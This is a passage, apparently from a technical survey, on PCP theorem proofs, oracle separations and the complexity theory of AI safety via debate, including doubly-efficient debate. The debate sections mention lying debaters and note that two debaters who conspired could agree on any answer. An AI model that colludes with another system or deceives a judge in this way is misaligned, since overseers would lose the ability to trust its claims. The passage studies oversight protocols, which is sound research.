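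Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, solved this by using fewer variables and a higher degree. The same million values fit into a 1,024 by 1,024 square, so a polynomial in two variables, with degree up to 1,023 in each, can represent them. Ignoring constant factors, each variable now needs about 400 × 1,024 values, and the table has about 1.7×10¹¹ entries. The verifier has to read more entries along each line, because determining a polynomial of degree 1,023 takes 1,024 values. For any ε > 0, their method can convert a proof of length L into a checkable one in time L^(1+ε). The checking time is a power of log L, with an exponent that grows in proportion to 1/ε.

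The paper called the result a transparent proof and applied it to formal mathematics. It cited the proof of the four color theorem, which relied on a long computer calculation, and the classification of finite simple groups, which filled an estimated 15,000 journal pages. If someone wrote out such a proof in full formal detail, a computer could convert it into a transparent proof, which a small device could check by sampling. The method also works for computations. In the paper's example, a single reliable PC monitors a "herd of supercomputers" with unreliable software and untested hardware.

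A verifier this fast has no time to read the whole statement either, so a prover could cheat by correctly proving a slightly different theorem. Babai and colleagues therefore require the statement to be written in an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different messages differ in many places. If the verifier accepts with more than a small probability, the statement it was given is close to the encoding of exactly one true statement, which a short calculation can recover.

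### Approximating the largest clique

Feige and his co-authors used these proofs to study a problem unrelated to checking, finding the largest clique in a graph. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. Finding the largest one is a standard hard problem, and they showed that even estimating its size is hard.

If a verifier tosses r coins and reads q bits of the proof, we can build a graph with one vertex for every combination of coin tosses and answers that leads it to accept. Two vertices are joined if their coin tosses differ and their answers agree on every proof bit they both include. All the answers in a clique fit together into one proof, so the size of the largest clique is the number of coin sequences on which the verifier accepts the best proof. With 10 coins and 3 bits read, the graph has at most 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 vertices. If the statement is true, some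 clique has 1,024 vertices, and if it is false, no clique has more than 512. An algorithm that always approximated the size of the largest clique within a factor of less than 2 could therefore distinguish the two cases. Repeating the test widens the gap to any constant factor.

The graph may have 2^(r+q) vertices, so researchers worked hard to reduce both r and q. Feige, Goldwasser, Lovász and Safra first observed that the proof of MIP = NEXP already implies that a fast clique approximation would make NEXP equal to EXP. With log n · log log n random bits and bits read, such an approximation would solve every NP problem in time n to a power proportional to log log n, which is close to polynomial. O'Donnell writes that the result "set PCP research ablaze". He notes that Anne Condon had found the first connection between interactive proofs and approximation slightly earlier, for a problem about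 products of matrices, but received little credit.

In *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*, Sanjeev Arora and Muli Safra reduced the number of random bits to a constant times log n, so the graph has polynomial size. This let them prove that approximating the largest clique within any constant factor is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

Their main new method was composition, which applies one proof system inside another. After tossing its coins, the verifier would normally read q bits and run a short check on them. The claim "these q bits pass the check" is a small NP statement, so the prover can supply a small checkable proof of it, and the verifier reads only a few bits of that proof. The q bits are the inner verifier's statement, and it must avoid reading all of them. It can do so if they are encoded with an error-correcting code, as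 the statement of a transparent proof is. The prover has to write an inner proof for every possible sequence of coin tosses. *Interactive Oracle Proofs with Constant Rate and Query Complexity* notes that the added length is exponential in the number of random bits, so it stays polynomial only when that number is about log n.

### The PCP theorem

Later in 1992, Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Szegedy reduced the number of bits read to a constant. They composed the algebraic proofs with another kind of proof, which is exponentially long but needs only a constant number of bits read. After enough composition the remaining statements are so small that even an exponentially long proof of them is short compared with n. The result is the PCP theorem:

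There is a constant q such that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time verifier that, on inputs of length n, tosses at most a constant times log n coins and reads at most q bits of a written proof, so that

- if the answer is "yes", some proof makes the verifier accept with certainty;
- if the answer is "no", the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever the proof contains.

In the notation above, NP = PCP[log n, 1]. The other direction is easy because c·log n coins give only n^c sequences, so an ordinary checker can try them all and read every bit the verifier might read. Nobody calculated q at the time, but O'Donnell reports a rumor that it was about a million. Twenty independent runs reduce the error to less than one in a million and still read a constant number of bits. Unlike the checker for transparent proofs, this verifier reads the entire statement, but it leaves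 most of the proof unread.

The statement being proved need not be algebraic. The permanent protocol depends on the permanent being a low-degree polynomial, but a 3-coloring of a graph is a list of colors. If the coloring fails at only one edge in a million, a reader who checks a few random edges will probably miss the error. The encoding adds redundancy, so any error affects a large part of the proof. This is why the theorem holds for all of NP and not only for problems with a convenient formula.

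To write the encoded proof, however, the prover must have the whole solution in explicit form. In the earlier example with four values, the entry at (3, 5) is

8·A(0, 0) − 10·A(0, 1) − 12·A(1, 0) + 15·A(1, 1),

so a single entry can depend on every value. The rules of the computation have to be explicit too. Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy write a computation as a coloring of a fixed graph in which only certain pairs of colors may appear at the two ends of an edge. A short formula says which vertices are neighbors, and the verifier evaluates its arithmetized form at numbers that do not correspond to any vertex. If one step of the computation merely consulted a black box, there would be no formula to evaluate there. The authors also stress that their method checks a computation as the user has specified it. If the user specifies the wrong computation, a transparent proof will confirm its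 result all the same.

### Dinur's proof by graphs

The proofs so far rely on three properties of low-degree polynomials. The first is distance, meaning that two different low-degree polynomials disagree on most inputs. The second is local checking, since a few values on a random line give evidence about whether a whole table is close to a low-degree polynomial. The third is closure under products. The product of two low-degree polynomials also has fairly low degree, so arithmetization can translate "and" into multiplication.

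In April 2005 Irit Dinur found a proof of the PCP theorem that needs almost none of this. It starts by restating the theorem. Each sequence of coin tosses leads the verifier to check a few bits, so the sequences together form a list of small constraints on the proof being checked. Some proof satisfies all the constraints if the statement is true, but every proof violates at least half of them if it is false. The PCP theorem thus means that one can convert any NP problem into a list of small constraints with this gap.

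In 3-coloring, each edge of the graph is a constraint on two vertices. When a graph with m edges has no 3-coloring, the best coloring may still violate only one edge, a fraction 1/m of the constraints. Dinur enlarges this fraction in rounds, each with three parts.

- Change the graph so that every vertex has the same small number of neighbors and the graph is an expander. In an expander, every set containing up to half of the vertices has many edges leading out of it, so a random walk soon spreads over the whole graph.
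- Make a new constraint out of every walk of t steps. Each vertex now has a longer label, which lists colors for all vertices within about t/2 steps, including itself. The new constraint compares the labels at the two ends of the walk and checks the old constraints that they cover.
- Shorten the labels again by composition, with a small inner proof for each constraint.

The second part amplifies the gap. If one edge in a million is violated, a random walk of 100 steps crosses a violated edge with probability almost 100 in a million. A cheating prover can try to hide violations by giving the same vertex conflicting colors in different labels. Dinur takes the most popular color for each vertex as the prover's real answer and shows that, because the graph is an expander, these conflicts create many new violations. For a walk of t steps, the violated fraction still grows at least in proportion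 to √t, until it reaches a constant.

Composition then reduces the fraction by a constant factor, but a large enough t makes up for this, so the fraction at least doubles in every round. If the fraction starts at one in a million, 20 rounds are enough. Each round multiplies the size of the graph by some constant C. After log₂ m rounds, the graph has grown by a factor of C^(log₂ m) = m^(log₂ C), which is polynomial in m.

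This proof relies mostly on expansion, where earlier proofs relied on the distance between polynomials. Checks are automatically local because every constraint involves only two vertices. The amplification step never multiplies codewords. The inner proofs still use error-correcting codes, but they prove statements of constant size, so even a very inefficient code is good enough. The constraints must still be explicit, since the prover and the verifier have to combine them along walks and write inner proofs about them.

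### Meir's proof by error-correcting codes

Dinur's method does not prove IP = PSPACE. Meir asked of that theorem, in *IP = PSPACE using Error-Correcting Codes*, whether polynomials matter only because they form a good error-correcting code. A formula with no satisfying assignment and a formula with exactly one have truth tables that differ in a single place, but the encodings of those tables differ in many places. Arithmetization, however, does not encode the truth table. The formula "x and not x" is always false, so the encoding of its truth table is 0 everywhere, yet its arithmetization is x(1 − x), which is −20 at x = 5. Meir's proof uses general codes instead of polynomials and makes the connection between arithmetization and encoding exact.

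He first showed that sum-check works for any tensor code, a code made by encoding the rows of a table and then its columns. Take the code that turns (a, b) into (a, b, a + b). Two different messages have encodings that differ in at least two of the three places. Encoding the rows and then the columns of the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) gives

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
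| 4 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose the prover claims that the four original numbers add up to 10. It sends the sums of the first two entries in each row, which are 3, 7 and 10. Adding codewords of this kind always gives another codeword, so these sums must form one too, and they do, since 3 + 7 = 10. The verifier checks this, picks one of the three rows at random, and continues with the claim about that row. A prover that claims 11 must send a different codeword, such as 4, 7 and 11. Any such codeword is wrong in at least two of the three places, so the verifier moves on to a false claim with probability at least 2/3. With polynomials, the chance that a false claim leads to a true one in a given round is at most the degree divided by the prime. With a general code, it is at most the fraction of places where two different codewords can agree, so Meir needs codes in which that fraction is small.

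Polynomials in several variables, with a limit on the degree in each, are tensor codes. Encoding a row corresponds to extending a polynomial in one variable, and encoding the columns adds a second. Sum-check therefore uses only the tensor structure and distance of polynomials.

Products are harder to replace. Multiplying two codewords place by place usually gives something outside the code. For example, (1, 2, 3) times itself is (1, 4, 9), and 1 + 4 is not 9. Meir solves this by writing one codeword in every row of a table and another in every column of a second table. With (1, 2, 3) in the rows and (2, 5, 7) in the columns, multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives rows (2, 4, 6), (5, 10, 15) and (7, 14, 21). Every row and every column is a codeword, so the product belongs to the tensor code. This allows one multiplication. Each extra one makes the codewords much longer, so Meir can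 use only a constant number of them, whereas polynomials allow many.

Meir therefore rewrites each formula so that one multiplication is enough. For instance, he replaces "x or (not x and y)" with "x₁ or (not x₂ and y)", in which every variable occurs once, and adds the condition that x₁ equals x₂. The verifier can easily compute any entry in the encoding of the new formula or of the condition, and multiplying the two encodings gives a codeword that agrees with the combined formula on true-or-false inputs. The degree reductions of Shamir and Shen make no sense for general codes, so for quantified formulas Meir adapts an idea from the 2008 protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. He uses sum-check itself to replace a claim about a codeword that is hard to compute with a claim about an easier one.

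Meir cautions that his codewords may not be able to replace arithmetized formulas elsewhere, for example in some proofs of the PCP theorem. However, codes whose codewords can be multiplied, including polynomial codes, have encodings much longer than the message, which turned out to be a drawback in later work on short proofs. According to *Local Proofs Approaching the Witness Length*, all known constructions of short checkable proofs relied on such codes. The paper instead uses tensor codes with much less redundancy, together with a procedure similar to sum-check. Its prover and verifier exchange several messages, and the verifier reads only a few places in each of the prover's messages.

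## Why do these theorems fail when the computation consults a black box?

The proofs by Dinur and Meir use less algebra than the earlier ones, but they still need an explicit rule for every step of the computation, and nobody can write down such a rule for an oracle's answers. IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP and the PCP theorem are false for some oracles, so no other method could prove them in those cases. Fortnow and Sipser constructed such an oracle for interactive proofs in 1988.

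### Changing one answer

Suppose an oracle answers "yes" or "no" to every string of bits, and a prover claims that it answers "no" to all strings of n bits. A single "yes" would refute the claim, so deciding whether the claim is true is a coNP problem relative to the oracle. A machine with polynomial memory can decide it by querying all 2ⁿ strings in turn. If IP = PSPACE held relative to this oracle, some polynomial-time verifier could check the claim with a prover's help.

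Suppose a verifier makes at most q queries and runs with an oracle that always answers "no". The claim is true, so some prover leads the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3. During this conversation, the verifier queries each n-bit string with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most q because it makes at most q queries. There are 2ⁿ strings, so for at least one of them, y, this probability is at most q/2ⁿ.

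Now change the answer at y to "yes" and leave all the others alone. The claim has become false, but a cheating prover can keep sending the messages that the honest prover would have sent before the change. For any given coin tosses, the conversation goes exactly as before unless the verifier queries y. The verifier therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least

2/3 − q/2ⁿ,

which is above the permitted 1/3 whenever q is less than a third of 2ⁿ. With n = 100 and a million queries, the change at y lowers the probability of acceptance by less than 10⁻²⁴.

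The opposite claim, that the oracle answers "yes" to some n-bit string, is easy to prove because the prover can name the string and the verifier can query it.

So far each verifier has its own bad oracle. To build one oracle on which they all fail, we list every polynomial-time verifier, which is possible because each is a finite program. We start with an oracle that answers "no" to every query and go through the list. For each verifier, we choose a length n at which it makes fewer than 2ⁿ/3 queries. n must also exceed the length of any string the earlier verifiers could have queried in their own tests. There are then two cases.

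- If no prover can lead the verifier to accept the claim for length n with probability at least 2/3, leave the oracle unchanged. The verifier fails on a true claim.
- If some prover can, change the answer at a string y that the verifier rarely queries. The verifier now accepts a false claim too often.

Later changes affect only strings too long for this verifier to have queried in its test, so they cannot undo its mistake. In the finished oracle, every verifier on the list is wrong about at least one length.

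The argument holds for any number of provers. If several provers keep their old strategies after the change at y, the verifier can still detect the change only by querying y. A written proof fails the same way, because its text can stay the same while the oracle changes.

However, only one half of IP = PSPACE fails, the claim that PSPACE is contained in IP. IP is still contained in PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can query the oracle wherever the verifier does, and so can still calculate the best prover's success probability. Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, in *Relativization*, trace the failure to unequal access. A machine with polynomial memory can query exponentially many strings, while a verifier can query only polynomially many in any one conversation. The two kinds of machine solve the same problems without an oracle, but adding one helps the polynomial-memory machine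 more.

An oracle can also remove a known difference between classes. NP and NEXP differ, and each can be described by written proofs that a verifier checks using randomness. Hartmanis and colleagues show that the two descriptions give the same class when the oracle solves the hardest problems solvable in exponential memory.

### Oracles with random answers

Fortnow and Sipser built their oracle to defeat each verifier in turn, so it might be a special case. In 1981, Charles Bennett and John Gill had suggested studying random oracles, in which a coin toss decides each answer. They conjectured that any relationship between complexity classes that holds for a random oracle with probability 1 also holds without an oracle. This became known as the random oracle hypothesis.

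Richard Chang, Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich and four co-authors refuted the random oracle hypothesis in a 1994 paper. They proved that IP differs from PSPACE with probability 1 relative to a random oracle, although the two classes are equal without an oracle. Their result also shows that IP = PSPACE typically fails for unstructured black boxes. Babai had already written in 1990 that the new theorems cast serious doubt on how well oracle results predict what is true without an oracle.

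A random oracle almost certainly doesn't answer "no" to every query, so a verifier could simply reject the claim that it does. *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Liu, 2020), which builds on the technique of Chang and his co-authors, therefore uses a question with a less predictable answer, which is whether the oracle has a winner. A winner is a t-bit string w for which the oracle answers "no" to all t of the queries (w, 1), (w, 2), …, (w, t). Each string wins with probability 1/2ᵗ and there are 2ᵗ strings, so on average there is one winner. The probability that there is none approaches 1/e, or about 37 percent, as t grows.

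Suppose a verifier correctly accepts the claim that there is no winner. Pick a string w at random and change its t answers to "no". The claim is now false, but a verifier that makes q queries has at most a q/2ᵗ chance of reading one of the changed answers. The altered oracle is just as likely to arise by coin tossing as the original. Each oracle without a winner can be altered in 2ᵗ ways, and at most 2ᵗ − 1 originals lead to the same altered oracle. The oracles on which the verifier is wrong therefore make up a substantial share of all oracles at every large length t. The probability that a given verifier is right at all lengths is 0, and because there are only countably many verifiers, with probability 1 none of them works.

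### Where the proof of IP = PSPACE breaks

The proof turns a computation into a quantified formula by repeatedly halving it until only single steps remain. Hartmanis and colleagues stress that a short formula can describe a single step because an ordinary machine changes only a few symbols at a time, following a small fixed table of rules. But the result of an oracle query depends on the entire n-bit query string and on a table of 2ⁿ answers. Arithmetization would need a formula for that table, and for an arbitrary oracle the only available formula lists all the answers. A 1977 theorem by John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant relies on the same property of ordinary machines. It states that a given amount of memory lets a machine solve more problems than the same amount of time does, and it also fails for some oracles.

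If the oracle is left in the formula as an unexplained symbol, sum-check ends with a claim about a point that the verifier cannot ask the oracle about. Suppose an oracle J takes two bits and returns 1 ("yes") for 11 and 0 ("no") for everything else. A lying prover claims that all four answers are "no", so that they add up to 0. It sends the zero polynomial for each variable in turn, and the verifier draws 5 for the first and 7 for the second. Every check so far succeeds, which leaves the claim that J's polynomial is 0 at (5, 7). The true polynomial is xy, which equals 35 there, so a verifier who knew this polynomial would catch the lie. But J accepts only bits, so the verifier cannot ask it about (5, 7).

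Lund and colleagues explain why their theorem does not relativize. The value of a permanent depends only on the matrix, so their protocol for checking permanents works relative to any oracle. But Valiant's theorem that the permanent is #P-complete fails relative to a sufficiently complex oracle. With an oracle, #P includes the problem of counting the n-bit strings that receive the answer "yes", and permanents cannot express this count unless the matrices contain the oracle's answers. Lund and colleagues add that Babai and Fortnow's description of #P by polynomials also fails in relativized worlds.

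### A verifier that can query a polynomial

In the example with J, the verifier lacks only the last value. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson studied what happens when the verifier can obtain such values by querying a low-degree extension of the oracle's table of answers. They say a theorem algebrizes if it remains true under this kind of access. For IP = PSPACE, this means that every problem a polynomial-memory machine can solve with an oracle A has an interactive proof in which the verifier may query a low-degree extension of A. In the example, the verifier asks for the value at (5, 7), receives 35 and rejects.

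Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that MIP = NEXP also algebrizes. The extra access does not make the result trivial, because a single query to the extension replaces only the last step of sum-check, and the prover still has to do the rest. Aaronson and Wigderson wanted a formal model that included arithmetization so they could also study its limits. Like relativization, the model led to proofs that the known methods cannot settle questions such as whether P equals NP.

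The verifier still has to get the extension from somewhere. For a judge J of two-bit questions, the multilinear extension is

(1 − x)(1 − y)·J(00) + (1 − x)y·J(01) + x(1 − y)·J(10) + xy·J(11).

At (5, 7) this becomes

24·J(00) − 28·J(01) − 30·J(10) + 35·J(11),

so every judgment counts. If J answers "yes" to 01, 10 and 11 and "no" to 00, the value is −28 − 30 + 35 = −23. This is the polynomial for "x or y" from the sum-check example, x + y − xy, which gives the same −23. Someone who knows that J computes "or" can find this value with three arithmetic operations, while someone who can only ask J needs all four answers. Without J(10), for example, the value could be −23 or 7.

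With n-bit questions, the coefficient of each answer is a product of n factors, one for each coordinate r of the point, and each factor is either r or 1 − r. Modulo a prime, this product is zero only if some coordinate is 0 or 1, so at nearly every random point the extension depends on all 2ⁿ answers. In the debate literature, the oracle often stands for human judgment. For 30-bit questions, evaluating the extension would then require 1,073,741,824 judgments, which would take about 34 years at one per second. Thirty bits hold about four typed characters, and the questions in that literature are far longer.

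The verifier could ask the prover for the value at (5, 7), but it would have to check the reply. The extension's value there is a weighted sum of all the judgments. Running sum-check on this sum leads to a claim about the extension at another random point, where the verifier cannot evaluate it either.

A low-degree extension is more realistic when someone has stored the black box's contents. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) observe in *How to Avoid Debate* that the standard method converts any database into a low-degree polynomial. The owner of the database can read every entry, which a verifier with only a few queries cannot do.

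### No savings on shorter computations

Fortnow and Sipser's claim concerns computations that use exponentially many oracle answers. If a computation makes only a million queries, the verifier can repeat it without a prover. A doubly efficient proof is meant to save the verifier most of that work, but oracle queries can make this saving impossible too.

The parity of N random yes-or-no answers is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, so changing any one answer changes the parity. Suppose a verifier accepts a true claim about the parity with probability at least 2/3. If we change the i-th answer but keep the prover's strategy the same, the claim becomes false, and the verifier must accept with probability at most 1/3. Its behavior can differ only when it queries the i-th answer, so it must query that answer with probability at least 1/3. The same holds for each of the N answers, so the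 verifier makes at least N/3 queries on average, which is at least 333,333 for a million answers. If an honest prover must always succeed and a dishonest one may succeed at most 1 percent of the time, that average rises to at least 990,000.

Chiesa and Liu proved general results of this kind for written proofs. For a deterministic computation of t steps, they asked whether a proof could let the verifier do substantially less than t work. For a nondeterministic computation, which checks a solution of up to about t bits, they asked whether the verifier could read substantially fewer than t bits of a proof. In the nondeterministic case, they allowed the verifier polynomially more time than the original check and as many oracle queries as it could make in that time.

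| Oracle | Less work than a deterministic computation | Fewer bits read than in a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | impossible | impossible |
| Random encoding of a group, as used in cryptography | not covered by the theorem | impossible |
| Random low-degree polynomial over a field of fixed size | not covered by the theorem | impossible |

"Impossible" means that some computations with the oracle allow no such saving, not that all of them are hard to check. For deterministic computations, Chiesa and Liu use a chain in which the oracle's answers at each stage determine the next questions. As with parity, changing the answers at one stage can change the end of the chain, so the verifier must look at each stage with probability at least 1/3.

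For solutions, the question is whether a winner exists. The prover can write down the winning t-bit string, and the verifier can check it with t queries. Suppose t is 100, but the verifier reads only 50 bits of the proof and makes a million queries. For any given coin tosses, those 50 bits can take 2⁵⁰ combinations of values, so across all possible proofs the verifier can query at most about 10²¹ strings. That is fewer than one in a billion of the roughly 10³⁰ candidates. If the verifier reads only a constant number of bits, as in the PCP theorem, the fraction it can query shrinks even further as t grows.

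These impossibility results assume soundness against every possible proof, however much computing power went into writing it. They also cover interactive proofs and interactive oracle proofs (in which the verifier reads only a few places in each of the prover's messages), because a single table can list the prover's reply to every possible conversation. The verifier can consult this table instead of the prover without running longer or reading more places. The table may be exponentially long, but the theorems don't limit the length of a proof.

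The result for low-degree polynomials may seem to conflict with algebrization. The difference is the size of the field, which stays fixed in Chiesa and Liu's theorem while the number of variables grows. The error bound for sum-check, which divides the number of variables times the degree by the size of the field, soon exceeds 1 and gives no protection. Their proof compares an oracle that always returns 0 with oracles of the form

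(b₁ − x₁)(b₂ − x₂)…(bₜ − xₜ),

where the b's are hidden numbers. With 100 variables modulo 2, one query distinguishes the zero oracle from only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of these polynomials. Modulo 101, it distinguishes the zero oracle from about 37 percent of them, so the argument no longer works.

Chiesa and Liu were interested in whether cryptographic proof systems could treat a hash function as an oracle. The question is practical because many of the computations that people want to prove correct use a hash function, which scrambles its input into a short string that looks random. If a proof system could treat the function as an oracle, the amount of computation needed for the proof would not depend on how complicated the function was. Cryptographers instead design functions with small arithmetic formulas, and the cryptocurrency Zcash uses an elliptic curve, Jubjub, chosen to suit its proofs. The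 impossibility results suggest that this effort is unavoidable. Paul Valiant (not the Valiant who studied the permanent) had met the same obstacle when he wanted to prove that a verifier using a random oracle had run correctly. He replaced the oracle with an actual hash function, whose steps a proof can describe.

This left the question open for arguments, which have to be sound only against cheaters with limited computing power. Researchers analyze many practical arguments in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a random oracle that both the prover and the verifier can query. An argument is succinct if checking it takes much less work than running the computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proved that no succinct argument in this model works for all computations that query the same random oracle.

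Parity shows why limiting the cheater's computing power does not help. A cheating prover can pick one of the N answers at random, pretend it is the opposite, and otherwise follow the honest prover's instructions. This takes hardly more work than being honest. If N is a million and the verifier makes 1,000 queries, it queries the altered answer with probability at most 1/1,000. The verifier therefore accepts the false parity almost as often as it would a true one.

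The 2025 theorem is about succinct arguments and random oracles, though Chen and colleagues describe it more broadly, as showing that no relativizing interactive proofs exist for all computations. Guan and colleagues list several constructions of relativizing succinct proofs for oracles with more structure. The parity argument also does not apply when changing a few answers would not change the result, as in a majority vote over a million answers with a large margin.

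## Which results behind AI debate depend on algebra, and which do not?

With one prover, a verifier needs at least 333,333 queries to check the parity of a million black-box answers. If a second prover argues for the opposite answer, one query is enough, and the protocol uses no polynomials.

Such protocols come from a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that said the most useful true things. In one example, the two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate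 follows this single line of argument until it reaches a point that the judge can settle, so the judge never hears a full comparison of the two places.

### Two players and a quantified formula

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the question and everything the debaters have written. With no debaters, this judge can answer questions in P. With one debater, who proposes a solution, it can answer questions in NP. If a second debater may reply once, the judge can answer questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes the test?", and each further turn adds one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE.

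We can rewrite any PSPACE question as a quantified formula, which Alice says is true and Bob says is false. They go through its variables from left to right, with Alice choosing the value at every "there is" and Bob at every "for all". The judge puts the values into the formula and declares Alice the winner if it is true. If the original quantified formula is true, Alice can always choose a value that keeps the rest of it true, whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob can always keep it false.

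In a debate over "for all x there is a y equal to x", Bob picks x = 1, Alice picks y = 1, and Alice wins. With the quantifiers swapped, Alice has to pick x first, so Bob picks a different y and wins. In both debates, the judge only compares two bits. Checking the swapped formula with a single prover required arithmetic modulo 101 and three random numbers, and the prover still had a small chance of getting away with a lie.

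No debate of this kind can decide a problem outside PSPACE, because the calculation that finds a single prover's best replies in polynomial memory also finds the best play for two debaters. The class of problems that such debates can decide is therefore exactly PSPACE, written DEBATE = PSPACE.

The judge tosses no coins and makes no errors. A single prover facing such a judge can prove only problems in NP, but in a debate the second player takes the place of the coins and the polynomials. The guarantee is weaker, because a debate protects the judge only if the debater on the true side plays well, whereas an interactive proof protects the verifier against every possible prover. Two debaters who conspired could agree on any answer.

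DEBATE = PSPACE relativizes, meaning that it still holds when everyone has an oracle, as long as the polynomial-memory machine's queries are short enough for the judge to repeat. The machine's computation can be halved as before, with Alice naming midpoints and Bob choosing halves until they disagree about a single step. If that step is a query, the judge puts the query to the oracle. The debate needs only this one answer, whereas arithmetization would need a formula for the oracle's whole table of answers.

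Debate still works with the oracle that Fortnow and Sipser built against interactive proofs. If Alice falsely claims that the oracle answers "no" to every string of n bits, Bob names a string with the answer "yes" and the judge checks it.

An example from Irving and colleagues shows how much the honest debaters may have to compute. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2ⁿ, and says how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong. Bob picks a half he says is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after n rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. For n = 100, the judge does about a hundred additions and one primality test. But Alice must know the exact count in whatever range Bob picks, and the best method the paper cites takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100.

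Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge does not necessarily limit what debaters can establish. It does not settle whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when the judges are human, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

### Why a relevant theorem should relativize

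In the proof, the judge is an algorithm with known code. A human judge is more like an oracle, because nobody can write down a formula for a person's answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds its theory on this comparison, using an oracle to represent human judgment and other outside information, such as search results or camera readings.

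Because IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem fail for some oracles, some debate theorists hold that a theorem about interactive proofs matters for human oversight only if it relativizes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, connect this requirement with a major line of research on oversight. To meet it, a protocol needs different provers. For PSPACE, one prover is enough without an oracle, but with an oracle two competing provers are needed. For NEXP, the two cooperating provers of MIP = NEXP must be replaced by two opponents, each open to a kind of questioning described below.

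The requirement is a rule of thumb, and it is open to several objections. It doesn't apply when the verifier is a program with known code, such as a checker for formal proofs, because the algebraic protocols then work unchanged. It also doesn't limit the debaters' computing power, so a theorem can relativize and still require honest debaters that nobody could build. Finally, a theorem that fails for random oracles might hold for oracles with more structure, and human judgment is not random. Recent single-prover protocols for oversight assume structure of this kind.

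### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want honest debaters that run in polynomial time, even when the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. They assume that some explicit procedure M answers the question in T steps with S bits of memory, consulting human judgment along the way. M can be a plan in ordinary language. The debate begins with Alice's claim that M outputs "yes".

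1. Alice writes down the complete state of M halfway through the computation.
2. Bob says which half contains an error.
3. They repeat this with the disputed half until it is a single step.
4. The verifier checks that step, and consults the human judge if the step calls for a judgment.

Suppose M counts how many of eight paragraphs in a contract a human judge would call clear. The answers would be yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes, no, yes, so the running count is 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. Alice claims the total is 6. She truthfully says the count is 3 after four paragraphs, so Bob disputes the second half. She truthfully says it is 4 after six, so Bob disputes the last two paragraphs. If she said it was still 4 after seven, she would have to claim that the last paragraph raised the count by 2, so she lies and says 5. Bob points to the seventh paragraph, the human says it isn't clear, and Alice loses.

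Only one of the eight judgments was necessary. With a million paragraphs, the debate takes 20 rounds and still needs only one judgment. The lower bound for a single prover does not apply to debate, because its proof relies on changing one answer while the prover behaves as before. In a debate, the honest opponent notices the change and points to it.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper states the general cost:

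- each honest debater needs time at most proportional to T log T,
- the verifier needs time at most proportional to S log T,
- the verifier makes a constant number of oracle queries.

Honest Alice runs M once. Honest Bob reruns the disputed parts, whose lengths halve each time, so his reruns also total at most a constant times T steps. The extra factor of log T comes from keeping track of the machine's position. For a million steps with 1,000 bits of memory, the verifier reads about 20 states, or 20,000 bits, and asks the human about at most one step.

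In the single-prover protocol by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, which works only without an oracle, the verifier's work grows with S². In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it grows with S. Their argument takes half a page and works for every oracle, but their verifier depends on having an honest opponent.

### When judgments vary

Real people do not always give the same answer to the same question. Irving and colleagues had already noted that halving works only for deterministic computations. If the steps are random, two honest runs can pass through different midpoints, so Bob cannot find an error by comparing Alice's midpoint with his own.

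Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a different protocol for this case. In each round, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. She and Bob each contribute a random number that the other cannot control, and their sum decides the bit. Bob may stop the debate at any round to dispute Alice's probability, and the verifier then collects many human answers to that one question. In the paper's example, Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one study out and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

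But many small errors can add up. If a plan succeeds only when a million steps all go right, reducing each step's probability of success from 1 to 0.999999 reduces the plan's from 1 to about 0.37. The theorem therefore assumes that changing each answer's probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final result by less than Kε. Honest debaters then need time proportional to K²T log T, the verifier needs on the order of K² human judgments, and the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5.

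If K does not grow with T, the number of judgments is constant but large. With the constants printed in the protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A version of the theorem checked by computer in the proof language Lean uses different constants, which the paper advises readers to trust over the printed ones.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to be able to carry out the entire argument. The PSPACE theorem had suggested that debaters could do better, defending an exponentially large argument by unpacking only the part in dispute. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they had found a serious difficulty with this in debates between people.

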